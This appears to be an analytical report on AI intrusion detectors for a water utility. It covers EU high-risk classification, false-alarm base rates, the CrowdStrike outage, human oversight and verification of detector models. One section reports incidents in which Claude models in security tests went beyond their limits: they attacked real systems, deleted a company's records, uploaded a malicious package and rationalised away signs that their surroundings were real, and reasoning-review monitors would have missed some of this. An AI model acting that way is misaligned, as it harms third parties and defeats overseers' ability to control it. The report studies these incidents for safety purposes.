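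The Commission could reply that the list of high-risk uses covers AI systems *intended* as safety components of infrastructure, and that a vendor of security software has no such intention. The infrastructure part of its draft guidelines follows this reading. It recognises only systems that perform a safety function, and leaves out the failure test that the Commission applies to products. This reading was tenable in May but has been harder to defend since July, because the new paragraphs apply to the whole Act. Until the Commission finishes the guidelines or a court rules, a vendor of version (c) cannot be sure whether its tool is high-risk.

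### AI security components in radio equipment

The exception covers only critical infrastructure. The Commission notes in a footnote that a cybersecurity component of an ordinary regulated product can still be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. This matters for devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which the EU regulates under its 2014 Radio Equipment Directive.

Some years before the guidelines, the Commission seemed to go much further. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* summarises a Euractiv story about an internal document on how the directive and the AI Act fit together. According to that document, AI components for cybersecurity and for access to emergency services in connected devices would be high-risk, even where a manufacturer could assess its own product by following official standards. Digital Watch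 calls this interpretation preliminary.

There are two conditions to check. The AI component must be a safety component, and the product containing it must be of a kind that requires assessment by an independent body. If an AI intrusion detector in a home router misses an attack, the attack might expose the family's bank details but would rarely injure anyone, so the detector would normally fail the first condition.

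A wireless valve on a gas pipe is a better candidate, because an intruder who opened it could cause an explosion. But it may not meet the second condition. The Commission observes in its draft that the directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without following any particular standard. The directive is stricter about other matters, including use of the radio spectrum and, for some connected devices, network protection, privacy and fraud prevention. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council ruled that an independent assessment does not count if a product needs it only because of risks other than those to health and safety. Their examples are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, but the wording is general enough to cover privacy and fraud.

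So the reported view no longer works as a general rule, and most AI security components in radio devices are probably not high-risk. Products like the gas valve are less certain, because a lawyer could argue that protecting the valve's network connection also protects people from explosions, so the independent assessment is not "solely" about other risks. The case for treating components that connect callers to emergency services as high-risk is stronger, because they are plainly required for people's safety.

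### The Cyber Resilience Act

Security tools that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules must still comply with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. It sets security requirements for most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers can assess ordinary products themselves, but "important" products, which include many security tools, face stricter rules.

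| Product | Class | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection and prevention systems | II | By an independent body, or through a European cybersecurity certificate at "substantial" level or higher where a suitable scheme exists |
| Firewalls | II | The same as for intrusion detection |
| Antivirus software | I | By the manufacturer if it fully applies official standards or an accepted equivalent; otherwise by an independent body |
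| Security monitoring systems that collect and analyse logs | I | The same as for antivirus software |

The main cybersecurity requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. The AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

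A product's class depends on its core functionality (recital reproduced by Springlex, 2024). Detection and prevention systems are both in class II, so all three versions of the utility's detector are too, whether they can alert, block or cut off. A product does not join that class merely because it contains a detector. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025), which describes the categories in detail, gives the example of a router with a built-in firewall. Building version (c) into a pump controller would therefore not by itself put the controller in class II, even though the detector would be closer to the pump.

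The independent body would mainly assess the detector's own security rather than how well it detects. The essential requirements, set out in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, cover the product's security properties and how its manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings, provide updates, protect data and limit the points where an attacker could get in. The requirements set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

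The law does allow some scrutiny of the learned model. The model is part of the product even if it runs on the vendor's servers, because the law covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work. An assessor could therefore ask who can alter the model or its training data. The law also requires a product to minimise its own negative effects on services provided by other devices and networks. An assessor could use this requirement to ask how often version (c) cuts off healthy controllers, which is the most relevant question the law permits about the model's mistakes. But the law sets no numerical limit, and an assessor who read the requirement narrowly might only check that the detector doesn't flood the network with traffic. Official standards written under the law could go further and prescribe detection tests.

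Manufacturers have more explicit duties regarding the model if their product is also a high-risk AI system. *Recital 77* of the AI Act says the cybersecurity risk assessment for such a product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks such as evasion. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. It must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

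Under the two laws together, an independent body has to check whether intruders can tamper with the utility's detector, but neither law requires it to check how often the detector is wrong. Accuracy becomes a legal requirement only if the detector is high-risk. Even then, the provider of an AI system for the water supply carries out the AI Act assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only listed use for which the Act can require an outside assessor. A verification programme that measured wrongful cut-offs would therefore not repeat work that EU law already requires independent assessors to do.

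### Classifying the utility's detector

Suppose the utility is in the EU and its government has designated it as critical. The utility could get the detector as a separate product or inside a new pump. If the detector comes inside a pump, EU machinery law applies and the exception for infrastructure may not apply. The table gives the most likely answers for a detector that the vendor describes only as a cybersecurity product.

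| Version | Sold separately to the utility | Built into a pump by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Alerts staff | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, unless the pump's safety depends on someone answering the alarm |
| (b) Blocks traffic | Probably not high-risk | Possibly high-risk, if blocking a legitimate command or missing a hostile one could endanger people |
| (c) Cuts off a controller | Uncertain | Probably high-risk, if losing control of the pump could endanger people and the pump needs independent assessment |

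If the detector is sold separately, it cannot become high-risk under the AI Act merely because the Cyber Resilience Act requires an independent assessment, because that law is not one of the product safety laws that can trigger the AI Act's high-risk rules. The detector can be high-risk only if its use is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

Version (a) is the easy case because it matches the Commission's grid example. Version (b) differs because dropping packets on the control network directly affects how operators run the pumps. The honeypot example supports leaving version (b) out, since the Commission accepts that a tool may neutralise threats and still be only a cybersecurity tool. But a honeypot is a decoy, so attacks on it do not interrupt the water supply.

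Version (c) is hard to classify because the exception and the failure test support different answers. Its purpose of stopping intruders favours the exception, but its failure may leave a pump running with nobody in control, which favours treating it as a safety component if people could be hurt. The better legal argument seems to be that version (c) is high-risk at a plant where a wrongful cut-off could injure someone, because the failure test is in an article and the exception is not. However, the Commission's draft supports the opposite conclusion, and vendors are more likely to follow the draft.

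In 2026, lawmakers changed the procedure for a built-in detector but kept the test. They moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law already requires independent assessment of some safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer might argue that this requirement does not cover a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

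### "Solely" and "intended purpose"

The word "solely" matters when a detector can notice failing pumps as well as intruders. If the vendor advertises both uses, cybersecurity is no longer the only purpose, and the Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting abnormal behaviour that could lead directly to physical harm. If the vendor mentions only intruders, the same software probably keeps its exemption. The rule thus gives vendors a reason not to mention a feature that could prevent accidents.

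Vendors have similar freedom over "intended purpose", because the provider determines it through the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. One vendor might write that version (c) "isolates compromised devices", and another that it "prevents dangerous pressure by isolating compromised devices". Only the second has clearly claimed a safety function. The failure test was supposed to limit this freedom, because it depends on how a system behaves rather than how the vendor describes it. That is a good reason to apply it to infrastructure as well as to products.

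A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to approve each action, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that high-risk systems must meet. In version (c), an operator's approval might therefore make the pumps safer without changing the detector's legal class. A provider also cannot avoid the category by splitting version (c) into a harmless detector and a separate AI agent that performs the cut-offs, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

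Providers of listed systems can also claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting documents before a person makes a decision. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly. It treats scoring or ranking items as more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending what to do in a particular case as more than preparation. A detector that scores traffic would therefore have trouble qualifying, and so would a language-model agent that recommends closing an alert.

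A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the rules start can also keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This condition is simple to apply to a lift, but a vendor may retrain a detector every month, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

The utility can also change the classification by accident. Suppose it buys version (a) and its engineers connect the alarm to a switch that cuts off pump controllers. This gives the detector a new purpose, and if the result is high-risk, the utility legally becomes the provider. The original vendor must normally hand over technical documents, explain how the system is known to fail, and give access for tests. Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council revised in July, the vendor owes none of this if it had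 clearly stated that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The utility would then be legally responsible for the accuracy of a model that it had no right under the AI Act to inspect.

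## Whether a detector's mistakes can injure people

Safety engineers consider whether a detector's mistakes can endanger anyone, and the failure test in EU law is based on the same question. For the water utility, the answer depends on how often the detector is wrong and what its alarms are connected to. People can easily underestimate how often it is wrong, because a detector can have excellent test scores even if nearly all its alarms are false.

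### A hundred attacks among ten million events

Suppose the utility's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. It then raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If *I* stands for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

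P(*I* | *A*) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098.

Most people overestimate the share of a detector's alarms that are real because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small site with two intrusions a day among about 100,000 events. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only about one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, that share would fall only slightly, to 58%.

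The false positive rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. If the utility's detector caught all 100 attacks instead of 99, it would add one true alarm to a list of 10,000 false ones. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase in attacks would also make half the alarms real.

Among the detectors Axelsson compared, the anomaly detectors raised at least ten times as many false alarms as his target allowed. Those detectors are now more than 25 years old, so the comparison is out of date, and he had to guess how often intrusions happen. His arithmetic still applies to any detector, however good its model.

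If staff spent five minutes on each false alarm, the utility would need more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts to check a day's worth. In practice, staff would raise the threshold, pass the alarms to an AI agent or stop reading them. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators will have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Version (a) of the detector, which only alerts staff, can contribute to an injury this way only if a real attack happens and nobody reads the alarm.

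### When each alarm triggers a block

In version (a), a false alarm can affect the pumps only if a person acts on it. Version (b) blocks traffic automatically, so 10,000 false alarms a day become 10,000 wrongful blocks, or about seven a minute. A utility that nobody ever attacked would have about as many.

With about 101 wrongful blocks for every correct one, automatic blocking reduces harm overall only if the average blocked attack would have done more than 101 times as much harm as the average wrongful block. Blocking web browsing in the utility's offices could easily meet this condition, since a wrongful block wastes a minute and a break-in can take weeks to clean up. Blocking commands to pumps might not, because stopping an operator's order to slow a pump could do the same damage as an intruder's order to speed it up.

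Waiting for more evidence can reduce wrongful blocks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that delay the response, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes a detector useless. For example, the utility could block traffic only after a second check with the same error rates also flagged it. If the two checks' errors were independent, the utility would stop 98 attacks a day with only ten wrongful blocks. But a new make of pump that causes errors in one check will probably cause them in the other, and the delay gives an intruder more time to act.

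Version (c) can cut a pump controller off from the network, so its mistakes have a more direct route to injury. Say 10,000 of the day's harmless events involve pump controllers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly cut off a controller ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. Suppose that in one cut-off in 100 the pump needs a correction that nobody can send in time, and that the relief valve fails one time in 50. The expected number of dangerous pressure surges is

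3,650 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.73 a year.

A utility would not tolerate ten wrongful cut-offs a day for long, but a detector that made far fewer could still be too dangerous. If the utility can tolerate one such surge in 1,000 years, it can allow only five wrongful cut-offs a year, a false positive rate of about 1.4 in a million. The utility could run the detector with the cut-off switch disconnected and count how often it would have acted. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about seven months of traffic without a false positive to show that the rate was low enough.

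Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats cut-offs and emergencies as independent. Storms and burst mains can set off false alarms just when operators most need to adjust the pumps. If half the cut-offs happened when a pump urgently needed a correction, five cut-offs a year would lead to a dangerous surge about once every 20 years. The seven-month test could also miss the problem if the weather was good throughout.

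### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon product that crashed customers' Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

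Falcon monitors a computer for signs of attack and can block malicious programs. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. This part also loads early when the computer starts, so that malware cannot run before it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. Falcon uses learned models, but also rules that the company's engineers write and send out between software releases. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule to catch attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20.

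This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike's automated tests used rules with the same feature, so they missed the mismatch too. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a specific value for the 21st input. The software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, went past the end into other memory, and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked the new rule beforehand, but it was also built for 21 inputs.

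Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that technicians had to go to each computer because they could not repair them over the internet. The researchers were already scanning US hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the weeks around it. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours.

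Airlines had cancelled about 4,400 flights worldwide by early evening US Eastern time, according to ABC News' *Your flight was canceled by the technology outage*. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over several days, Fortune (2024) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes emergency dispatchers in Phoenix writing down callers' details by hand, and police in Middletown, Ohio, giving out other numbers because 911 calls were not getting through. In Ocean City, Maryland, the outage reportedly affected alarms that automatically call the fire department.

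It is harder to say whether anyone was injured. Tully and colleagues measured whether systems responded, not what happened to patients, and some hospitals may have had ways to keep working. They cite evidence that unplanned losses of clinical systems raise the risk of medical error, but note that general data on how patients fare are lacking. At a congressional hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell said that hospitals had cancelled surgeries, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). The outage clearly disrupted care that people's safety depends on, but these sources don't give a number of injuries.

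A fault in ordinary software, not in a learned model, caused the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as "separate and distinct" from Falcon's AI, and Falcon would have crashed in the same way without any AI. The outage is good evidence that a security tool can do harm, since there was no attacker and the computers would have kept running without the tool. But it is not evidence that learned detectors make dangerous mistakes. A funder who wanted to prevent a repeat would do better to pay for a proof that the software never reads past the end of a list, which requires no machine learning research.

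Better release procedures would also have helped. Swalwell recalled that Symantec, another security company, crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates gradually. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these rules after its own outage in 2024.

The way CrowdStrike distributed the update is relevant to learned models, however, because a bad update can produce false alarms everywhere at once. The calculations for the utility assumed that false alarms were scattered over time. If a retrained model began to treat a common hospital program as malware, every customer that allowed automatic blocking could lose that program on the same morning. CrowdStrike lists sudden jumps in false positives among the failures that staged releases should contain. A tester who measured only the average false positive rate at one site would not learn how many sites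 could fail together.

### Human approval in industrial plants

CISA and its partner agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions, partly because a model can produce a plausible but false answer that misleads the people running the plant. Version (c) need not contain a language model, but cutting off a pump could well be a safety decision. If the utility put a language-model agent in charge of the cut-offs, it would go against the agencies' advice.

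The agencies recommend human approval for AI control, but this works badly if most alarms are false. An operator who receives 101 false requests for every real one may start refusing them all, including the real one. Another may approve them all because disconnecting a suspicious machine seems cautious. CISA recognises part of this problem. It tells plant owners to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true ones. In its example, a fictional company considering AI to predict generator failures requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for operators to act on them.

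Human oversight is therefore useful only if the detector has a low false positive rate, and a utility can't make up for a poor detector by adding an approval button. The operator also needs a way to check whether the detector is right. CISA suggests training staff to compare an AI system's output with other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses. At a pumping station, an operator might compare the detector's warning with a pressure gauge that does not use the same network.

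CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. A plant should therefore be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly, and its emergency procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. For version (c), staff would need a quick way to reconnect a controller. They could not reach it over the network, so this might be a switch at the pumping station, though that would not help much if the nearest engineer were two hours away.

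These are warnings about what could happen, and the CrowdStrike outage had a different cause, so a funder cannot learn from either how often a learned detector's wrong verdict has hurt someone. The case for treating version (c) as dangerous depends on what the plant would do if operators lost control of a pump, which engineers can work out before anyone is injured.

### AI agents that act on real systems

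Engineers can list everything version (c) can do, because its only action is to cut off a controller. A language-model agent with a login can do whatever that login permits, including things nobody thought to list. Several incidents during security tests in 2026 are relevant to such agents, though not to detectors that only produce a score or an alert.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic's follow-up in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. They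 were also running without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products.

In one case, a model attacked a real company and deleted some of its records because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. One model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points.

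Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of one exercise, the worst-performing model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures come from attack exercises with no permitted solution, so they are not an estimate of how often an agent defending a water utility would do damage.

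The errors could still occur in defensive work. An agent responding to an intrusion has to identify the right machine, and a utility may have dozens of controllers with similar names. The agent may also have to tell whether it is working on a test system or a live one. Testing on separate equipment is unsafe if someone has left a connection open between the test network and the pumps. An agent that believed it was in a simulation might then cut off a working controller to see what happened.

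Correct isolation would not remove every risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A utility that deliberately gives an agent access to its live network is in a similar position, because only the agent's judgement and permissions limit how it uses that access. Permissions are easier to check than judgement, and a read-only account would keep the agent from directly operating a pump.

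Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A human supervisor could be misled in the same way, so an operator who has to approve a cut-off at the utility should see the original traffic and the current pump readings as well as the agent's explanation.

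## Whether anything useful can be proved about a learned detector

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, including networks that detect malware. Most of these proofs cover small changes to a single input, but attackers are seldom limited to small changes. A few guarantees hold for every possible input, but they only describe how the detector's score responds to changes. The vendor of the utility's detector could therefore offer a valid proof without establishing what the utility cares about, which is whether the detector catches attacks.

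### A detector with two inputs

Suppose a very simple version of the utility's detector uses only two features of each machine on the network. The first, *x*₁, measures how many commands the machine sends to pump controllers. The second, *x*₂, measures how many other messages it exchanges. An operator's computer does plenty of both, so many commands with little other traffic look suspicious, and so does a flood of other messages. The detector computes

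*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2·max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂) − 1

and flags the machine if *f* is above 0. Each "max" is a unit of the kind found in many neural networks, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

An intruder's machine at (1.0, 0.5) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. The vendor wants to prove that the detector would still flag it if each feature moved by up to 0.1. Testing a thousand nearby points can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. A verifier instead looks for a lower limit on the score that holds across the whole region.

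The quickest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest value at each step. Here *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is at least 0.3, so the first term is at least 0.6. The second term is at least 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, which isn't enough to prove a flag, because a flag requires a score above 0. The bound is too low because the method uses *x*₂ = 0.6 in the first term and *x*₂ = 0.4 in the second, although *x*₂ must have the same value in both.

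Exact analysis avoids this mistake. Throughout the region, *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂ and both are positive, so the score simplifies to 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1. Its lowest value, at (0.9, 0.6), is 0.2, which is positive, so the flag holds throughout the region. The same formula proves that the flag holds for any change smaller than 1/6 in each feature, whereas interval arithmetic can prove this only for changes smaller than 0.1.

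Exact analysis takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each unit may pass on its input or return zero, so *n* undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Modern verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose, a strategy known as branch and bound.

Suppose the intruder sends the same commands but adds routine requests until *x*₂ reaches 1.0. The score becomes 2 × 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the attack passes. Too many added requests would push the score back up, but an intruder who sends 5% fewer commands can escape detection with any *x*₂ from 0.9 to 1.0. The proof was sound, but it covered only changes of up to 0.1, and the intruder raised *x*₂ by 0.5 because extra messages take almost no effort to send. A realistic threat model would have let the intruder raise *x*₂ as far as they liked.

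### Proofs about malware classifiers

Real malware classifiers have thousands of inputs, but some are small enough to verify. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to separate malware from harmless programs using 2,381 features, such as a file's size and how random its contents look. The largest network had one hidden layer of 16 units, and all three were about 99% accurate. The team then used two verification tools to check, for each of 100 programs, whether moving every feature by a small percentage of its range could change the verdict.

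When features could change by 0.01% of their range, the tools proved that the verdict would hold for 94 to 100 of the programs, depending on the network. At 0.1%, they proved it for only 19 to 34. A classifier can evidently be 99% accurate even when few of its verdicts can be proved to hold under tiny changes. Each check took about a second or less on average.

Many of those tiny changes are impossible, however. A file either has a debugging section or doesn't, so that feature can't change by 0.1% in a real file. Robinette and colleagues therefore ran the test again, changing only continuous features and counts with a large range. The tools now proved 96 to 100 of the 100 verdicts for changes of 0.1%. But by the team's classification, only 39 of the 2,381 features are of these kinds, and the proofs apply only if the other 2,342 stay the same. A malware author who adds a software library would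 probably change many of those at once.

These percentages also need care because they combine results for malicious programs, about 43% of the total, with results for harmless ones. A proof about a harmless program guarantees that the detector will also classify anything close enough to it as harmless, including malware built to resemble it. Such a proof helps prevent false alarms but not missed attacks, so a buyer would want separate figures for the two groups.

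The team also trained networks to sort known malware into 25 families, using a 64 × 64 greyscale image of each file. When every pixel could change by up to 3 shades out of 255, the tools proved 62–82% of the verdicts. For the largest network, one tool took an average of 710 seconds per image and the other took 43. When pixels could change by up to 2 shades, one of the tools proved the verdicts on all five samples of several families for every network, but on none of the five samples of the Autorun.K family for any network. Even a perfect proof about these networks would not stop malware from passing as harmless, because they only sort files already taken to be malware.

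Verification tools have since become much better at this kind of problem. An annual competition tests whether they can prove a property of a standard network or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a malware benchmark of 150 questions about three networks, which have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 150, with 121 proofs and 29 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which its developers entered partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, settled 149. On a set of hard image-recognition questions, the winner settled only 63%. Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle for malware networks of this size.

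The value of the 121 proofs is harder to judge. The organisers had not obtained a written description of the malware benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) does not include one either. The benchmark's files are public, so a specialist could look up how much each input may change. But the competition's reports contain no explanation of why a malware author would be limited to those changes.

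The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that in the main track of the 2026 competition, nnenum, one of the two tools in Robinette's study, gave 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, two of them on the malware benchmark. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer in the whole track. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds. A score very close to the threshold may fall on different sides of it on different machines. Anyone who relies on a verified detector therefore has to trust the verifier too, though the organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

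AI is already making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a verifier named Vibecheck in two months. It came second of 13 tools in a competition, with about 97% of the winner's score, and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

### Certificates for traffic detectors

Exact methods have not scaled to language models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing can handle such models because it treats them as black boxes. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common verdict. If that verdict wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the original input can overturn it. More precisely, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning verdict has a probability *p* above one half, the verdict holds for every change of total size less than

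*R* = σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Because *p* is an estimate from a limited number of runs, the guarantee is statistical. It also applies only to the majority vote, so the detector has to use the vote in service.

*BARS* adapts this method to systems that analyse network traffic. Adding the same noise to every feature gives a weak guarantee, so *BARS* searches for noise whose shape and size suit the model's decision boundary. In tests on three traffic-analysis systems, it gave tighter guarantees than existing methods, but these still cover only limited changes to the numbers that the model receives.

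*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models changes an attacker makes to the traffic itself, such as padding packets to make them longer, delaying them, or inserting dummy packets. This is much closer to how the intruder defeated the two-input detector. The method works with a range of model designs and ways of representing traffic, and the published software, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), comes with two sets of recorded traffic, so a vendor could try it on recordings from a water utility. A certificate would still need limits on padding, delay and the number of dummy packets, which an intruder with a whole night to work in may exceed.

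*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) shows how much can depend on that limit. Li applied smoothing to two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, that classify written descriptions of network traffic. Li first sorted the traffic features by who controls them. Depending on the dataset, a remote attacker can directly set 14 to 27 of them, such as port numbers and the number of packets sent. The attacker can only indirectly influence others, such as the overall rate of traffic, and has no control over what the server sends back.

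Li added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly. On one dataset, the smoothed detector then gave no verdict in 8% of cases, down from 68%. Most of this improvement came from training and testing with the same kind of noise. Compared with a rival that was also trained on its own kind of noise, choosing these features gained only 4 to 19 percentage points on that dataset.

Training made a larger difference. Li measured certified accuracy, the share of cases with a correct and guaranteed verdict. Models trained only on clean traffic reached 14–57%. Models trained with noisy copies as well reached 68–100% on two of the three datasets. On the third, the standard training method gave at most 24%, but adding more noisy copies raised this to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

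These are good results for models of this size, but the guarantee is narrow. Li asks whether it covers an attacker who can move each controllable feature by 0.05, on a scale where the full range is 1. With 14 such features, the total change is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. On the first two datasets, 55–100% of cases had a correct verdict and a guarantee that reached that far. Li's threat model also includes attackers who can move each feature by 0.15 or 0.30, and at 0.15 the total change is already about 0.56. Li used 200 noisy copies to estimate *p*, and even if all 200 agree, the guarantee at the standard noise level (σ = 0.25) reaches only about 0.46. No certificate at that setting can therefore cover either of these stronger attackers. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the traffic harder to classify.

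Some features, such as the flags in a packet's header, are either 0 or 1, so switching one is a change of size 1. Li reports median guarantees of 0.45 to 0.96 across the noise levels, so a typical certificate doesn't cover an attacker who switches a single flag. Li treats the guarantee as cautious because a small change can't flip a flag, but an intruder who writes the packets can set the flag directly. Sending more packets also changes the overall traffic rate, which the certificate assumes is constant. An attack padded with extra packets may therefore fall outside the guarantee even if every direct change is small.

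Li's procedure also takes a lot of computation. It runs the model 220 times for each certificate, 20 times to pick a verdict and 200 to test it. For the 10 million events a day in the earlier example, this comes to 2.2 billion runs, or about 25,000 a second. The utility could reduce the number of runs by certifying only the events that a less compute-intensive detector had flagged, but any attack that this first detector missed would never reach the certified one.

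### Why nobody can specify "malicious"

None of these certificates requires a definition of an attack, because each starts from a labelled example. But closeness to an example is a poor substitute for a definition. Padded attack traffic can look very different from the original and do the same damage, and a command that sets a pump to 95% speed may differ from a safe one by a single digit.

A proof that the detector flags every malicious command and no others would be better. The utility's detector can't meet that specification, because an intruder's command from an operator's computer may have the same features as a genuine one. Any function *f* would then give both commands the same score, and flag both or pass both. Adding features such as the staff rota or the maintenance schedule would help against a careless intruder, but one who had read the rota could wait until the operator was on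 shift.

Whether an order is harmful may also depend on the state of the plant. Running a pump at full speed is correct when firefighters need water, but dangerous if a valve downstream is closed. Engineers can specify some of these conditions, for example by requiring that pressure never exceed a safe limit. But once they have specified the limit, an ordinary pressure switch can enforce it, whoever sent the order.

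Malware scanners have a further limitation, even when the definition is clear. Suppose "virus" means any program that spreads copies of itself. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no scanner can always identify such programs correctly. A program could run the scanner on its own code, then spread if the scanner reports that it is harmless and do nothing if the scanner reports that it is a virus. The scanner would be wrong either way. A scanner can still be right nearly all the time, but no scanner can be proved right about every program.

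### Guarantees for every input

Developers can instead specify how the score must respond when an attacker changes something. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define five such properties and show how to train classifiers that have them. Monotonicity means that raising a chosen feature *j*, with everything else fixed, never lowers the score:

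if *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

Stability means that changing one feature, by any amount, moves the score by no more than a constant *c*:

if only feature *j* differs, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *c*.

Two of the other properties require that an attacker cannot overturn the classifier's high-confidence verdicts by altering only features that are easy to change. The last property limits how much the score can move when every feature changes slightly.

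A global guarantee of this kind applies to all inputs, whether or not they resemble the test data. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because the data in security work change so often. Even if 96% of test samples have a local certificate, 96% of next year's traffic may not. But monotonicity would still hold after the utility replaced its controllers, so padding would not lower the score, although the detection rate might fall.

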